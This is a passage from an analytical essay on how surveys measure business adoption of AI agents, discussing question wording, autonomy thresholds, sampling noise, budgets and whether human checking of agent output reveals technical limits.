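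The word "routine" excludes trials. Without it, a company with one abandoned pilot could count as an adopter. Gartner's 37% probably includes many narrow uses, since a separate Gartner survey (2026) found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI of any kind across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach.

The question also sets a minimum level of autonomy, which most surveys leave out. In a survey for Gartner (2025), only 15% of managers in charge of business applications were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. Adoption can rise while autonomy falls. CIO Dive reports that between the second and third quarters of 2025, the share of KPMG's respondents deploying agents rose from 33% to more than 40%, while the share who had people oversee AI because they didn't trust it rose from 45% to more than 60%. A follow-up question could record whether someone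 checked all of the agent's results, a sample or none.

Survey questions have to keep the same wording from year to year. KPMG's figure rose from 42% in September 2025 to 62% a year later, but the first figure covers companies that had deployed agents, while the second, as Blake describes it, also includes companies still developing them. If a statistical office has to change a question, it can ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one for one round, so that forecasters can convert old figures into new ones.

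KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) had 204 respondents in the second quarter, when 53% were deploying or developing agents. If the third-quarter sample was similar in size, chance alone could produce a difference of nine or ten points, about as large as the reported rise to 62%.

### Why adoption may trail capability

Even if agents suddenly became fully reliable, adoption surveys would take time to reflect it. In DSIT's survey, 71% of the firms that had adopted AI had first considered it for about a year. A company that began considering agents in December 2025 would have assessed models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours. When it deployed one a year later, the leading horizon was roughly 40 hours. Adoption figures for late 2026 therefore partly reflect what managers thought of much weaker models.

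Budgets also slow adoption. Gartner's respondents expect IT budgets to grow by 3.7% in 2027 and funding for agents to grow by 31.8%. If agents account for 5% of a company's IT budget, that increase would use more than two-fifths of the budget's growth. Besides the problems with data, trust and integration that managers report, companies may also have to reorganise work before agents can do much of it. Only 5% of the organisations in Deloitte's 2026 survey said their business processes were highly prepared for agents, although all of them were at least piloting some.

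Large and small organisations can buy the same models, but large ones have more money, more specialists and more functions in which to try agents. The number of functions matters because McKinsey's survey counts an organisation as an adopter if it is scaling agents in just one. If every function had an independent 5% chance of scaling agents, 23% of organisations with five functions would count as adopters, and 40% of those with ten. That is almost exactly the gap McKinsey found between small and large organisations. But the number of functions doesn't explain why the share of adopters grew so much at large organisations and not at all at small ones.

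Slow adoption is poor evidence that agents are still too unreliable. The results of human checks would be better evidence. Suppose a company has reorganised its work around agents, but its staff still check everything the agents produce. If they reject one result in five, the agents' unreliability is holding the company back. If they reject one in 500, the checking is more likely to continue because of habit, regulation or fear of a rare but expensive mistake.

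Tracking agent use after a better model comes out would also help show what limits adoption. If technical limits still hold it back, companies that already use agents should give them more work within weeks, because nothing else about their business has changed. If the main limits are budgets and organisation, use should grow at much the same pace whether or not a new model has appeared. Surveys that record only whether a company has deployed agents can't detect either pattern, because a company gives the same answer whether it has one agent or a thousand.

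When companies cancel agent projects because of "unclear business value", one of the causes in Gartner's forecast, the underlying problem may be technical rather than managerial. An agent has no clear business value if correcting its work takes as long as doing the work by hand.

In October, OpenAI's agents finished less than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, even though the company has fewer of the usual organisational obstacles than almost any other. Technical limits probably still restrict adoption for work of that length. For shorter and more routine tasks, the surveys don't distinguish the effect of technical limits from that of other obstacles.
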